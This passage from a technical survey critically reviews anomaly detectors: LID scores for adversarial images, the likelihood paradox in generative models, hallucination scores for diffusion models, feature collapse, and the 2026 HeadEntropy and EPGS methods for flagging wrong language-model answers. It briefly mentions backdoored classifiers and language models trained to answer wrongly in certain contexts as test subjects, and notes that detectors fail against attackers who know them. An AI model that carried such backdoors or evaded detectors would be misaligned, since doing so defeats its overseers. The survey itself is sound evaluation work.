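Good results on an OOD benchmark show that a score changes with the source of the input, but not that the network processed the foreign inputs in an unusual way. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with five untrained networks with random weights. Several standard detectors still flagged blurred photographs at rates better than chance, but rated noisy ones as more normal than the originals. An untrained network hasn't learned a normal way of recognising objects, so the detectors must have been responding to properties of the images. Repeating a test on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to check a Jacobian or LID score for the same problem.

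A poor result is also ambiguous. The score may have missed a real difference in processing, or there may have been little difference to find, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where activations for dogs overlapped with those for cats. An OOD benchmark can't settle this because its labels record where each input came from, not how the network computed its output. Telling these cases apart requires models with a known unusual process, such as the backdoored image classifiers in BackdoorBench or the language models that researchers trained to give wrong answers in particular contexts for the quirky-model datasets.

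## Flagging unusual images

Deliberately altered images and faulty images from a generator tend to have a higher LID than normal images. Images from a foreign source that mislead generative models tend to have a lower LID, so the right threshold depends on the kind of anomaly. Jacobian and gradient scores can miss foreign images because a classifier may barely respond to whatever makes them foreign.

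### Adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) argued that such images should have a high LID. An attack can change every pixel, so the altered image probably lies slightly off the manifold of real images. Its neighbours would then come from several parts of the data and together span more directions. Density may not distinguish these images from normal ones. In one of the paper's illustrations, an adversarial point and a normal point have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, but the adversarial point has an estimated LID of 4.36 and the normal point 1.53.

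They built a detector as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Make an attacked copy of each image, and another copy with random noise of the same size.
3. Run all three batches through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, estimate every image's LID with the MLE, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the clean batch.
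5. Train a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the LIDs from all layers, to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones.

The noisy copies teach the detector not to flag every small disturbance.

Ma and colleagues tested five attacks on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers (SVHN). The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to almost 1. In all 15 cases, it beat a detector that combined two earlier scores, one based on the density of training activations and the other on how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 against the strongest attack, Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong label. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on the simplest attack, which changes the image in a single step, still reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93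 on the other four.

These scores probably do not measure a local dimension. With ten classes, a batch of 100 contains only about nine other images of the same class, so the 20 nearest neighbours must include images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, LID worked best at the last layer, which outputs the class probabilities. If a clean image there is about 0.01 from the nine others in its class and 1.4 from the next eleven images, its estimated LID is about 0.45. An attacked image halfway between two classes is about 0.7 from every image in both. If those distances range evenly from 0.65 to 0.75, its estimated LID is about 14. The detector may therefore have largely measured whether the classifier's output was split between two classes, which the maximum softmax probability measures more directly.

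If so, the detector should do worse when the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found exactly that. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the wrong label's logit has to lead. Ma and colleagues had used only κ = 0. Lu and colleagues raised it, and trained detectors either on the same κ that they tested or on a mixture of all five values. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

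| κ | AUROC, same κ | Share caught, same κ | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 0.82 |

Training on the mixture made the detector worse, even though the mixture had five times as many adversarial examples. This may be because a weighted sum can't flag high LIDs for some attacks and low LIDs for others.

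Detection rates depend on the type of attack too. The elastic-net attack also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on this attack caught only 43% or 65% of its images, depending on how the attack chose its final image. Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on one network and tested them on another. On MNIST, the strongest of these fooled the second network about 98% of the time, and the detector caught 31% of them. Detection rates were even lower on CIFAR-10, but many of those images did not fool the second network, so there was less of an attack to detect.

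Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, improved the detector by keeping information that the LID estimate averages away. For example, in the version of the MLE that both papers use, which has *k* in the numerator, neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 and neighbours at 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 and 1.0 both give an LID of about 3.5. Their multiLID detector keeps the logarithm of each neighbour's relative distance as a separate feature, which gives 260 features per image with 20 neighbours at 13 layers. They also replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn more complicated rules.

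The tests compared multiLID with the original LID detector on six attacks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The original detector did well on most of the attacks, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only 0.60 for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and 0.62 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. MultiLID had an AUROC of 1.00 for every attack, dataset and network. Most of the improvement came from the separate features, since logistic regression on the same features also scored almost perfectly.

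A perfect score in every case is a reason to check the test for flaws. Ma and colleagues' published procedure compares each attacked image with the clean batch that contains its original, so the original can be one of its neighbours. A detector in use would not have that original. Lorenz and colleagues used the same evaluation setting, and a classifier that receives each neighbour's distance separately could more easily use an unusually close match. Repeat experiments should take the reference images from a separate set.

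MultiLID also depends heavily on the attacks in its training data. After training on the single-step attack, the random forest detected Carlini and Wagner's images with an AUROC of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.52 on ImageNet. In other cases, the detector still ranked attacked images above normal ones, but its threshold no longer separated them. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector trained on DeepFool had an AUROC of 1.00 on a multi-step version of the single-step attack but an accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Lorenz and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they note that they tested each attack separately with fixed settings. Detectors of this kind have failed against attackers who know about them.

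### The likelihood paradox

A generative model offers another way to look for foreign images, but it often gives them a higher likelihood, or probability density, than normal images, as Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. This happens even though training raises the likelihood of normal images. When they trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to flag house numbers from SVHN, the AUROC was 0.063, because the flow nearly always gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than real CIFAR-10 images. Yet the images such a model generates look like its training data and never like house numbers.

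Their explanation relies on the difference between density and probability mass, which is density multiplied by volume. For example, a model of points in a plane might spread nearly all of its probability evenly over a square with sides of length 1, where the density is about 1. It puts the remaining millionth on a strip 1 long and one ten-millionth wide. The density in the strip is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁷ = 10, ten times as high as in the square, but only one generated point in a million lands there. The strip is practically a line, so its LID is 1, while the LID in the square is 2.

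The effect can be far larger for images. If a region extends a distance σ in *d* directions and a much smaller distance ε in the other D − *d*, its volume is roughly σ^d · ε^(D − d). Reducing *d* by one multiplies the volume by ε/σ. If ε is a tenth of σ, a region with 20 fewer dimensions has 10²⁰ times less volume. A model could assign the smaller region ten billion times the density of the larger one and still almost never generate an image from it.

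This explains why the paradox runs in only one direction. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images and vary in fewer ways, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give them a high density while assigning them almost no probability mass. A model trained on house numbers can't do the same for CIFAR-10 images, because a high density over such varied images would add up to a large mass, and the model would then generate them. The argument doesn't explain why a model would raise the density around kinds of images it wasn't trained on. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the models mainly capture fine detail and correlations between pixels, which images from other datasets may share.

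They propose to treat an image as normal only if both its likelihood and its LID are high. With thresholds *a* and *b*, the rule is:

flag *x* if log p(x) < *a* or LID(x) < *b*

The LID here describes the surface that the model has learned, so it is estimated from the model. For a flow, the estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off in the Jacobian of the map from latent variables to image. The cut-off is set so that the counts for training images match the estimates from local PCA. Neighbour-based estimates would be misleading because they tend to be high for any image far from the training data.

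The table shows AUROCs for a flow and a diffusion model. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and CelebA contains faces:

| Normal | Foreign | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
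| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Adding LID greatly improves detection where likelihood alone fails worst, though the results for faces remain mediocre. The comparison somewhat favors the combined rule, because at each false-positive rate Kamkari and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that catches the most foreign images. The combined AUROC therefore can't be lower than the AUROC for likelihood alone, since setting *b* low enough removes its effect. Someone building a detector would have to choose both thresholds without seeing the foreign images, and would probably get worse results.

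Much of the benefit may also come from detecting that an image is simple, which doesn't require estimating dimension. One competing method corrects the likelihood using the image's compressed file size. With the same flows, it reached an AUROC of 0.835 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.939 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. On Omniglot it reached 0.935, better than the LID rule. However, when SVHN was the normal data and CIFAR-10 was foreign, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771. The LID rule avoids this problem because it can only add a reason to flag an image, not cancel a correct alarm from the likelihood.

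### Faults in generated images

A diffusion model trained on photographs of hands sometimes generates a hand with six fingers. The skin and lighting look right, but the structure is wrong. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (May 2026), Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues linked these structural hallucinations to high LID. They argue that the model has learned directions of variation that real hands don't have, such as a changing number of fingers.

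The first score is based on the Jacobian of *G*, the fixed function that turns a starting noise vector into an image when a diffusion model adds no randomness during sampling. The method perturbs the starting noise slightly, with standard deviation β in each coordinate, and measures the variance of the resulting images. For small β, this variance is approximately β² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

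A high sum of squared singular values can mean that the generator stretches legitimate directions a lot or that it has extra directions. For example, singular values of 3, 3 and 0 give a sum of 18, while 2, 2 and 2 give only 12 despite the additional direction. LID should reflect only the number of directions. Sobieski and colleagues estimated LID with Yeats and colleagues' denoising method, averaging over 32 noise samples.

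For the first test, they generated 128 hands, and one person labelled each as correct or faulty. LID separated the two groups best, followed by the Jacobian score and then by an earlier score that measures how much the predicted image fluctuates during generation. The advantage was much less clear on four other datasets. The table gives the AUROCs there, together with the share of faulty images before and after a correction based on LID:

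| Images | LID | Jacobian score | Faulty, original | Faulty, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.57 | 0.66 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Human faces | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.66 | 0.67 | 37.3% | 10.2% |
| Simple shapes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 25.8% | 9.4% |

None of these AUROCs is high enough for a useful filter. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that LID beats the Jacobian score in almost all cases, but they base this partly on other metrics. LID has the higher AUROC only on simple shapes. They also report results at the best noise level for each dataset, so a filter with a noise level chosen in advance could do worse. The theory requires very little noise, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the best level was 0.001 for digits and 0.37 for simple shapes.

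The correction, called Intrinsic Quenching, works better than the filter. During the last part of generation, it estimates the LID of the emerging image. If the estimate is above a threshold set from other generated images, the method nudges the image in the direction that lowers the estimate. The share of faulty hand images fell from 29.3% to 9.0%, compared with 25.8% for the best competing method. Two machine-learning researchers judged the images without being told which method had produced each one. They chose the corrected hands as among the best in 68% of comparisons, against 40% for the originals. But each method always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the judges could have learned to expect better images in one place. The improvement on animal faces was within the margin of error.

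This does not show that extra dimensions cause the faults, because the correction could work in another way. Sobieski and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that it also moves images towards nearby peaks in the model's density, and this alone could remove rare, malformed images. One of their experiments supports this explanation. It used points in a plane that formed 25 clusters, each already spread in both available directions, so the model could not have added extra dimensions. The correction still reduced the share of points far from every cluster from 20.2% to 8.9%.

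The method is also harder to use with a general-purpose image generator. In a small test on Stable Diffusion XL, with 64 images and three judges, it reduced the share of faulty hands from 77.1% to 53.1%. No single setting corrected every kind of fault. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that an extra finger in front of a plain wall or a normal hand in front of an elaborate pattern might produce a high LID. A detector for varied images would therefore have to compare each image with others of similar complexity.

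### Gradient scores for classifiers

A gradient score measures how strongly some quantity responds to a small change. Kamkari and colleagues tested one of the simplest, the length of the gradient of a flow's log-likelihood with respect to the image. Its AUROC was 0.722 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as foreign, but 0.200 with the datasets swapped, which means it usually rated a foreign image as more normal than a normal one. Reversing the score's sign would correct the second result but make the first worse than chance.

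Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, instead differentiate with respect to the classifier's weights. They expect an unfamiliar image to require a larger change to the network. During training, the correct label determines which change to make, but a detector has no correct label, so they use an artificial one that marks every class as present. They calculate the gradient of the resulting error, take its squared length for each set of weights, and give these values to a small neural network trained to separate normal images from anomalous ones.

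The norm of a layer's weight gradient is related to the Jacobian but isn't the same measurement. If a fully connected layer receives an activation *a*, and the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output is *g*, the gradient for its weights is the matrix g·aᵀ. The norm of that matrix is ‖g‖ · ‖a‖, where ‖g‖ depends on the sensitivity of the later layers and ‖a‖ is the norm of the activation. A high score may therefore only mean that the activation had a large norm, which one can check without computing derivatives.

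With a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of 0.999 on SVHN, compared with 0.971 for the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more similar to CIFAR-10's, it scored 0.858, below both the Mahalanobis distance (0.895) and the maximum softmax probability (0.877). The gap between the gradients of normal and foreign images also shrank as the classifier's training data became more varied. It was largest for a network trained on handwritten digits and smaller for one trained on ImageNet, which suggests that detectors may work less well on broadly trained models.

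The high scores should be discounted somewhat because Lee and colleagues trained the detector on examples from the same foreign dataset they tested it on, whereas the maximum softmax probability requires no foreign images. Some of the signal also seems to have come from the way other researchers prepared the data. The AUROC was 0.999 on small versions of LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, but 0.922 on a corrected version.

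### Feature collapse

Gradient scores and activation distances can both fail if the classifier ignores the directions in which foreign images differ. Let *f* be the part of the network that converts an image into features for the final layer. The difference between the features of a normal image *x* and a foreign image *x′* is the accumulated effect of the Jacobian along the line between them:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt

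If the Jacobian shrinks the direction x′ − x almost to zero at every point on the line between images x and x′, the two images have almost the same features. This is known as feature collapse, a term used in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021).

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the network's only feature is the first one, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the normal data, x₂ is always close to 0. The foreign input (5, 100) has the same feature as the normal input (5, 0), so no distance or density calculated from the features can separate them. The Jacobian spectrum doesn't help either, because the Jacobian is (1, 0) at both points. Detecting the foreign input would require examining the input itself or an earlier layer that still contains x₂.

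Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards classifiers for separating the known classes and not for preserving other differences. The dogs that landed among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment may be an example. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) also reports that a more sophisticated output layer isn't enough on its own, because the features may collapse before they reach it.

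### Networks that preserve distances

The usual remedy is to train the network so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. For all pairs of inputs, the features should satisfy

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

where K_L and K_U are positive constants and *d* is a distance between inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse. The upper limit prevents tiny changes to an image from moving its features far away. If *d* is the ordinary distance between pixel values, the condition implies that every singular value of the Jacobian lies between K_L and K_U.

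A classifier can't strictly satisfy the lower limit if it has fewer features than inputs. For example, a network that reduces the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image to 640 features has to ignore at least 2,432 directions at every point. The limit can at best hold for the directions in which images vary, which is why *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* defines *d* on the data manifold. But then the limit doesn't guarantee that the network preserves the directions in which a foreign image leaves that manifold.

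DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) encourages the network to preserve distances by penalising Jacobian norms that are too large or too small during training. It then scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre. However, constraining the norm can't guarantee that the network preserves every direction. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1.41, 0) have nearly the same Frobenius norm, but the second removes one direction.

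*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). Its output layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The earlier layers use spectral normalisation, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as normalising each weight matrix by its largest singular value throughout training. This limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

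Spectral normalisation gives only the upper limit. The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a block computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1, then the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.9, one block can shrink a distance by at most a factor of ten, but ten blocks could shrink it by a factor of ten billion or stretch it about 600 times. In a deep network, the method's success must therefore come from how training turns out in practice.

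*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP normalises only the convolutions, although batch normalisation, which rescales activations, can also stretch distances. The upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances holds only if both are constrained. The paper also avoids an extra layer that would have reduced the features to 25 dimensions, because this would have increased the risk of collapse.

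Mukhoti and colleagues' method, DDU, is simpler. They train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit a separate Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. An image is suspicious if its features have a low density under all of them. This resembles the Mahalanobis distance, except that each class has its own covariance matrix. They compared the methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 25 runs:

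| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five-network ensemble | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

The score for the ordinary classifier is the entropy of its class probabilities. DDU does better than this classifier on all three foreign datasets and roughly matches an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks and so needs about five times as much computation. DUQ does worse than the ordinary classifier everywhere. SNGP's results depend on the data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal dataset and Tiny ImageNet as foreign, its AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.815 for the ordinary classifier and 0.831 for DDU.

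The table doesn't isolate the benefit of preserving distances, because DDU also uses a different score from the ordinary classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using images of handwritten digits as normal data and images of clothing as foreign data. The feature densities of the two datasets overlapped in two older networks without residual connections, but not in a ResNet with spectral normalisation. The networks differed in architecture as well as normalisation, so either could explain the result.

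Another practical advantage of DDU's separate scores is that they distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous but not unfamiliar. In DUQ, such a digit can lie far from both class centres and look as unfamiliar as a picture of a shoe. DDU uses the class probabilities to measure ambiguity and the feature density to measure unfamiliarity.

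The main drawback of all these methods is that they require training the network differently. DUQ and SNGP need special output layers and extra settings to tune, and in the table DUQ lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, DUQ's Jacobian penalty is also slower and less stable than spectral normalisation. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) notes that spectral normalisation takes less compute but needs residual layers, and that both approaches may still discard useful information about individual images.

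Preserving distances can also cause false alarms. A classifier that normally ignores lighting may now have to represent it, so a photo of an ordinary dog in unusual light could be flagged as unusual. If the aim is to examine an existing model, retraining it under these constraints produces a different model, which may compute its answers differently.

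## Flagging wrong language-model answers by sensitivity

Two methods published in 2026 try to detect wrong answers by measuring how easily part of a language model's computation would change. HeadEntropy measures how easily the model's attention would shift. Embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS) adds noise to the prompt and measures how much a gradient changes direction. Both identify wrong answers better than chance on most models, but their inventors' explanations are less convincing than the results.

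### HeadEntropy

Each transformer block contains several attention heads, which draw information from the available tokens in different proportions. A head computes a raw score xᵢ for each token, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how much the weights would change if the scores changed slightly. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and its derivative with respect to another token's score xⱼ is −pᵢpⱼ. The trace of this Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore

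tr(J) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Since the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is also the sum of its singular values. If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, the squared weights add up to 0.25 and the trace is 0.75. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the trace is about 0.06, so a small change in the scores would barely change the head's attention weights.

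HeadEntropy averages the trace over tokens and all heads in the model, and treats a high average as a sign of a wrong answer. The model already computes the attention weights, so the method needs no derivatives or training and adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate the answer.

Ostmeier and colleagues expect this to work because training should sharpen the attention patterns behind well-learned associations until further training hardly changes them. In their example, a parent asks whether to give a 500 mg aspirin tablet to someone who weighs 24 kg and has a fever. The model recommends half a tablet. The dose is right for the weight, but the weight implies a child, and children with a fever should avoid aspirin because of its link to Reye's syndrome. They suggest, without measuring it, that the attention behind the dose calculation is sharp, while the attention that would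 connect the weight to the danger is diffuse.

The Jacobian here is taken with respect to the attention scores, not the input, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. A head that puts all its weight on one token has a trace of 0, but it still passes on any change in the information it copies from that token. A head can also have a high trace because its function is to average over many tokens, and further training might not change such a head at all. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they didn't measure. Diffuse attention is also common in normal use. In the small reasoning model that *Chaos in reason* examines, the entropy of the attention weights was between 40% and 80% of its maximum.

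Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether learning sharpens attention by running 1,000 trivia questions with their correct answers through five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they selected the 10% of questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability. At every step, the trace on these questions fell below that of the middle 80%, with a pooled change of −0.0035. The trace on the 10% whose correct answers had lost the most probability was similar to that of the middle group.

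The effect is statistically clear but tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. It also describes how attention to the same question changes during training, whereas a detector has to compare different questions in a finished model. Attention may differ between those questions for reasons unrelated to how well the model learned the answers.

### HeadEntropy compared with other scores

Ostmeier and colleagues tested HeadEntropy on five models and five datasets, which covered trivia, questions about several linked passages, medical exams, fact checking and mathematics. Its mean AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best of six other scores that need no training. Its AUROC was 0.806 on the medical questions and 0.668 on the linked passages, higher than any of the other scores. It was slightly behind another score on mathematics, trivia and fact checking, where its AUROCs were 0.879, 0.693 and 0.632.

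The results vary much more between models. The table compares HeadEntropy with five of the other scores:

- Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.
- Stated certainty is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer.
- The LLM-Check score is a statistic of the attention in one late layer.
- Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to newly generated text.
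- ICR tracks how the layers update the residual stream.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 |
| Stated certainty | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| LLM-Check | 0.501 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.611 |
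| ICR | 0.522 | 0.773 | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.465 |

HeadEntropy scores highest on all three Qwen3 models, but ICR and LLM-Check score higher on Gemma. On Llama, HeadEntropy is close to chance and token entropy is far better. The overall average favours HeadEntropy because three of the five models are Qwen3 models. If each model family is weighted equally, HeadEntropy averages 0.69 and token entropy 0.67.

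Llama is the only one of the five models that answered without first writing out its reasoning, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave its poor result as an open question. One possible explanation is text length, since attention spread evenly over *n* tokens has a trace of 1 − 1/n, which grows with *n*. The test data also included answers cut off at 768 tokens, which are long and were probably marked wrong. The baselines do not include length, so it's unclear how much of the result on reasoning models depends on it.

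Training a classifier on the separate values for each head raised the mean AUROC to 0.867 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the same as a classifier trained on the model's final activations achieved. On a new dataset, its mean AUROC fell to about 0.74, no better than the plain average, and that of the classifier trained on activations fell to about 0.6. Someone without labelled examples from the intended task therefore loses little by using the plain average.

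### Embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) is mainly about "stubborn hallucinations", wrong answers that a model gives confidently and consistently. For example, Llama 3 names Oracle as the world's first teletext service, when the correct answer is Ceefax. Such errors should be hard to detect with scores based on uncertainty.

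Their explanation uses the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own answer. The loss varies with the model's weights, like height across a landscape. Liew and colleagues suggest that correct facts lie in wide, flat basins because many overlapping features support them, whereas persistent errors lie in narrow, steep ones because the model has memorised a sparse or noisy pattern. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the greatest curvature in any direction.

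Calculating the Hessian of a large model is impractical, so EPGS uses a cheaper procedure:

1. Generate an answer and use a separate model to find the named entity in it, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. Compute the loss on the entity's tokens and its gradient *g* with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of the prompt's embeddings, and compute the new gradient *g′*.
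4. Calculate the score S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)), where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A high score counts as a sign of a wrong answer. If *g* is (3, 0) and *g′* is (0, 3), the score is 3. If *g′* is (6, 0), the score is 0, even though the noise doubled the gradient. For very small noise, the change in the gradient is the gradient's Jacobian with respect to the embeddings, multiplied by the noise. EPGS therefore measures how sensitive a possible weight update is to the noise, rather than how sensitive the answer is.

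The method takes longer than uncertainty scores because it needs two backward passes. Scoring the trivia set with Llama 2 took 263 seconds, compared with 123 for entropy-based scores and about 2,850 for two scores that analyse activations across several sampled answers.

### Results on ordinary and confident errors

Liew and colleagues first tested all answers from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four datasets. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.69 to 0.97. The highest scores were on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems.

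They then looked for stubborn errors by sampling five answers to each question and keeping only the questions where the model's answers were consistent. The table compares EPGS with the best of six other scores on each test:

| Model and dataset | All answers, EPGS | All answers, best other | Consistent answers, EPGS | Consistent answers, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.687 |
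| Llama 2, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.702 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.678 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS scores highest in every comparison, but on consistent answers its lead is large only on SQuAD. The filter also seems to have left substantial differences in confidence among the remaining answers. A score based on disagreement between samples reached 0.761 on them with Llama 3 on Natural Questions, and it could have done no better than chance if they had all been equally certain.

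The results also depend on how the researchers labelled answers as wrong. The figures above use BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. When Liew and colleagues instead labelled all the answers by word overlap, EPGS was best in only 6 of the 12 combinations. They attribute this to correct paraphrases that share few words with the reference. That is plausible, but both methods depend on the quality of the references. For example, they present "GED" as a stubborn hallucination in response to a question about a certificate earned after high school, for which the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate".

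### Does EPGS measure curvature?

The theoretical argument for EPGS is a theorem that links noise in the prompt to the Hessian. It assumes that the gradient is zero without noise, as it would be at the exact bottom of a basin. Noise in the prompt then has roughly the same effect as a small shift ν in the weights, and the new gradient satisfies

‖g′‖ ≲ λ_max · ‖ν‖

But the EPGS score multiplies everything by ‖g‖, which the theorem assumes to be zero, so under that assumption every answer, right or wrong, would score zero. The theorem also concerns the length of *g′*, which the score ignores. Liew and colleagues reply that a large random change in the gradient will usually change its direction too, but this doesn't resolve the problem with ‖g‖.

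In practice *g* is rarely zero, and its length depends heavily on the model's confidence. Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The gradient of the loss with respect to their logits has a length of 0.57 if the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.6, and 0.014 if the probability is 0.99. The first factor in the score may therefore partly measure uncertainty, and none of the paper's ablations tests that factor alone.

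Liew and colleagues estimated λ_max for 50 correct and 50 wrong answers by Llama 3, all with a probability above 80%. The estimates had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score and were on average 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers. This is more direct evidence of a link between EPGS and curvature, but curvature also depends on confidence. With two possible tokens, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the logits is 2p(1 − p), which is about 2.5 times as large at a probability of 0.86 as at 0.95. Comparing correct and wrong answers with matched probabilities would show whether curvature helps identify wrong answers beyond what confidence already does.

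The noise is also too large for the theory, which relies on a local approximation. At the default setting, the total length of the noise was about 8 times that of the original embeddings in Llama 2, 14 times in Llama 3 and 47 times in Mistral. Noise this large probably destroys most of the prompt. If the noisy gradient then points in a nearly random direction, the second factor will be close to 1 for every answer, and the score will depend mainly on ‖g‖.

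Liew and colleagues say that changing the noise level by a factor of 1,000 alters performance by less than 2%, which they take as evidence that the difference in curvature extends over a wide region. Their own results for Llama 2 contradict this:

| Noise level | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
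| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 |

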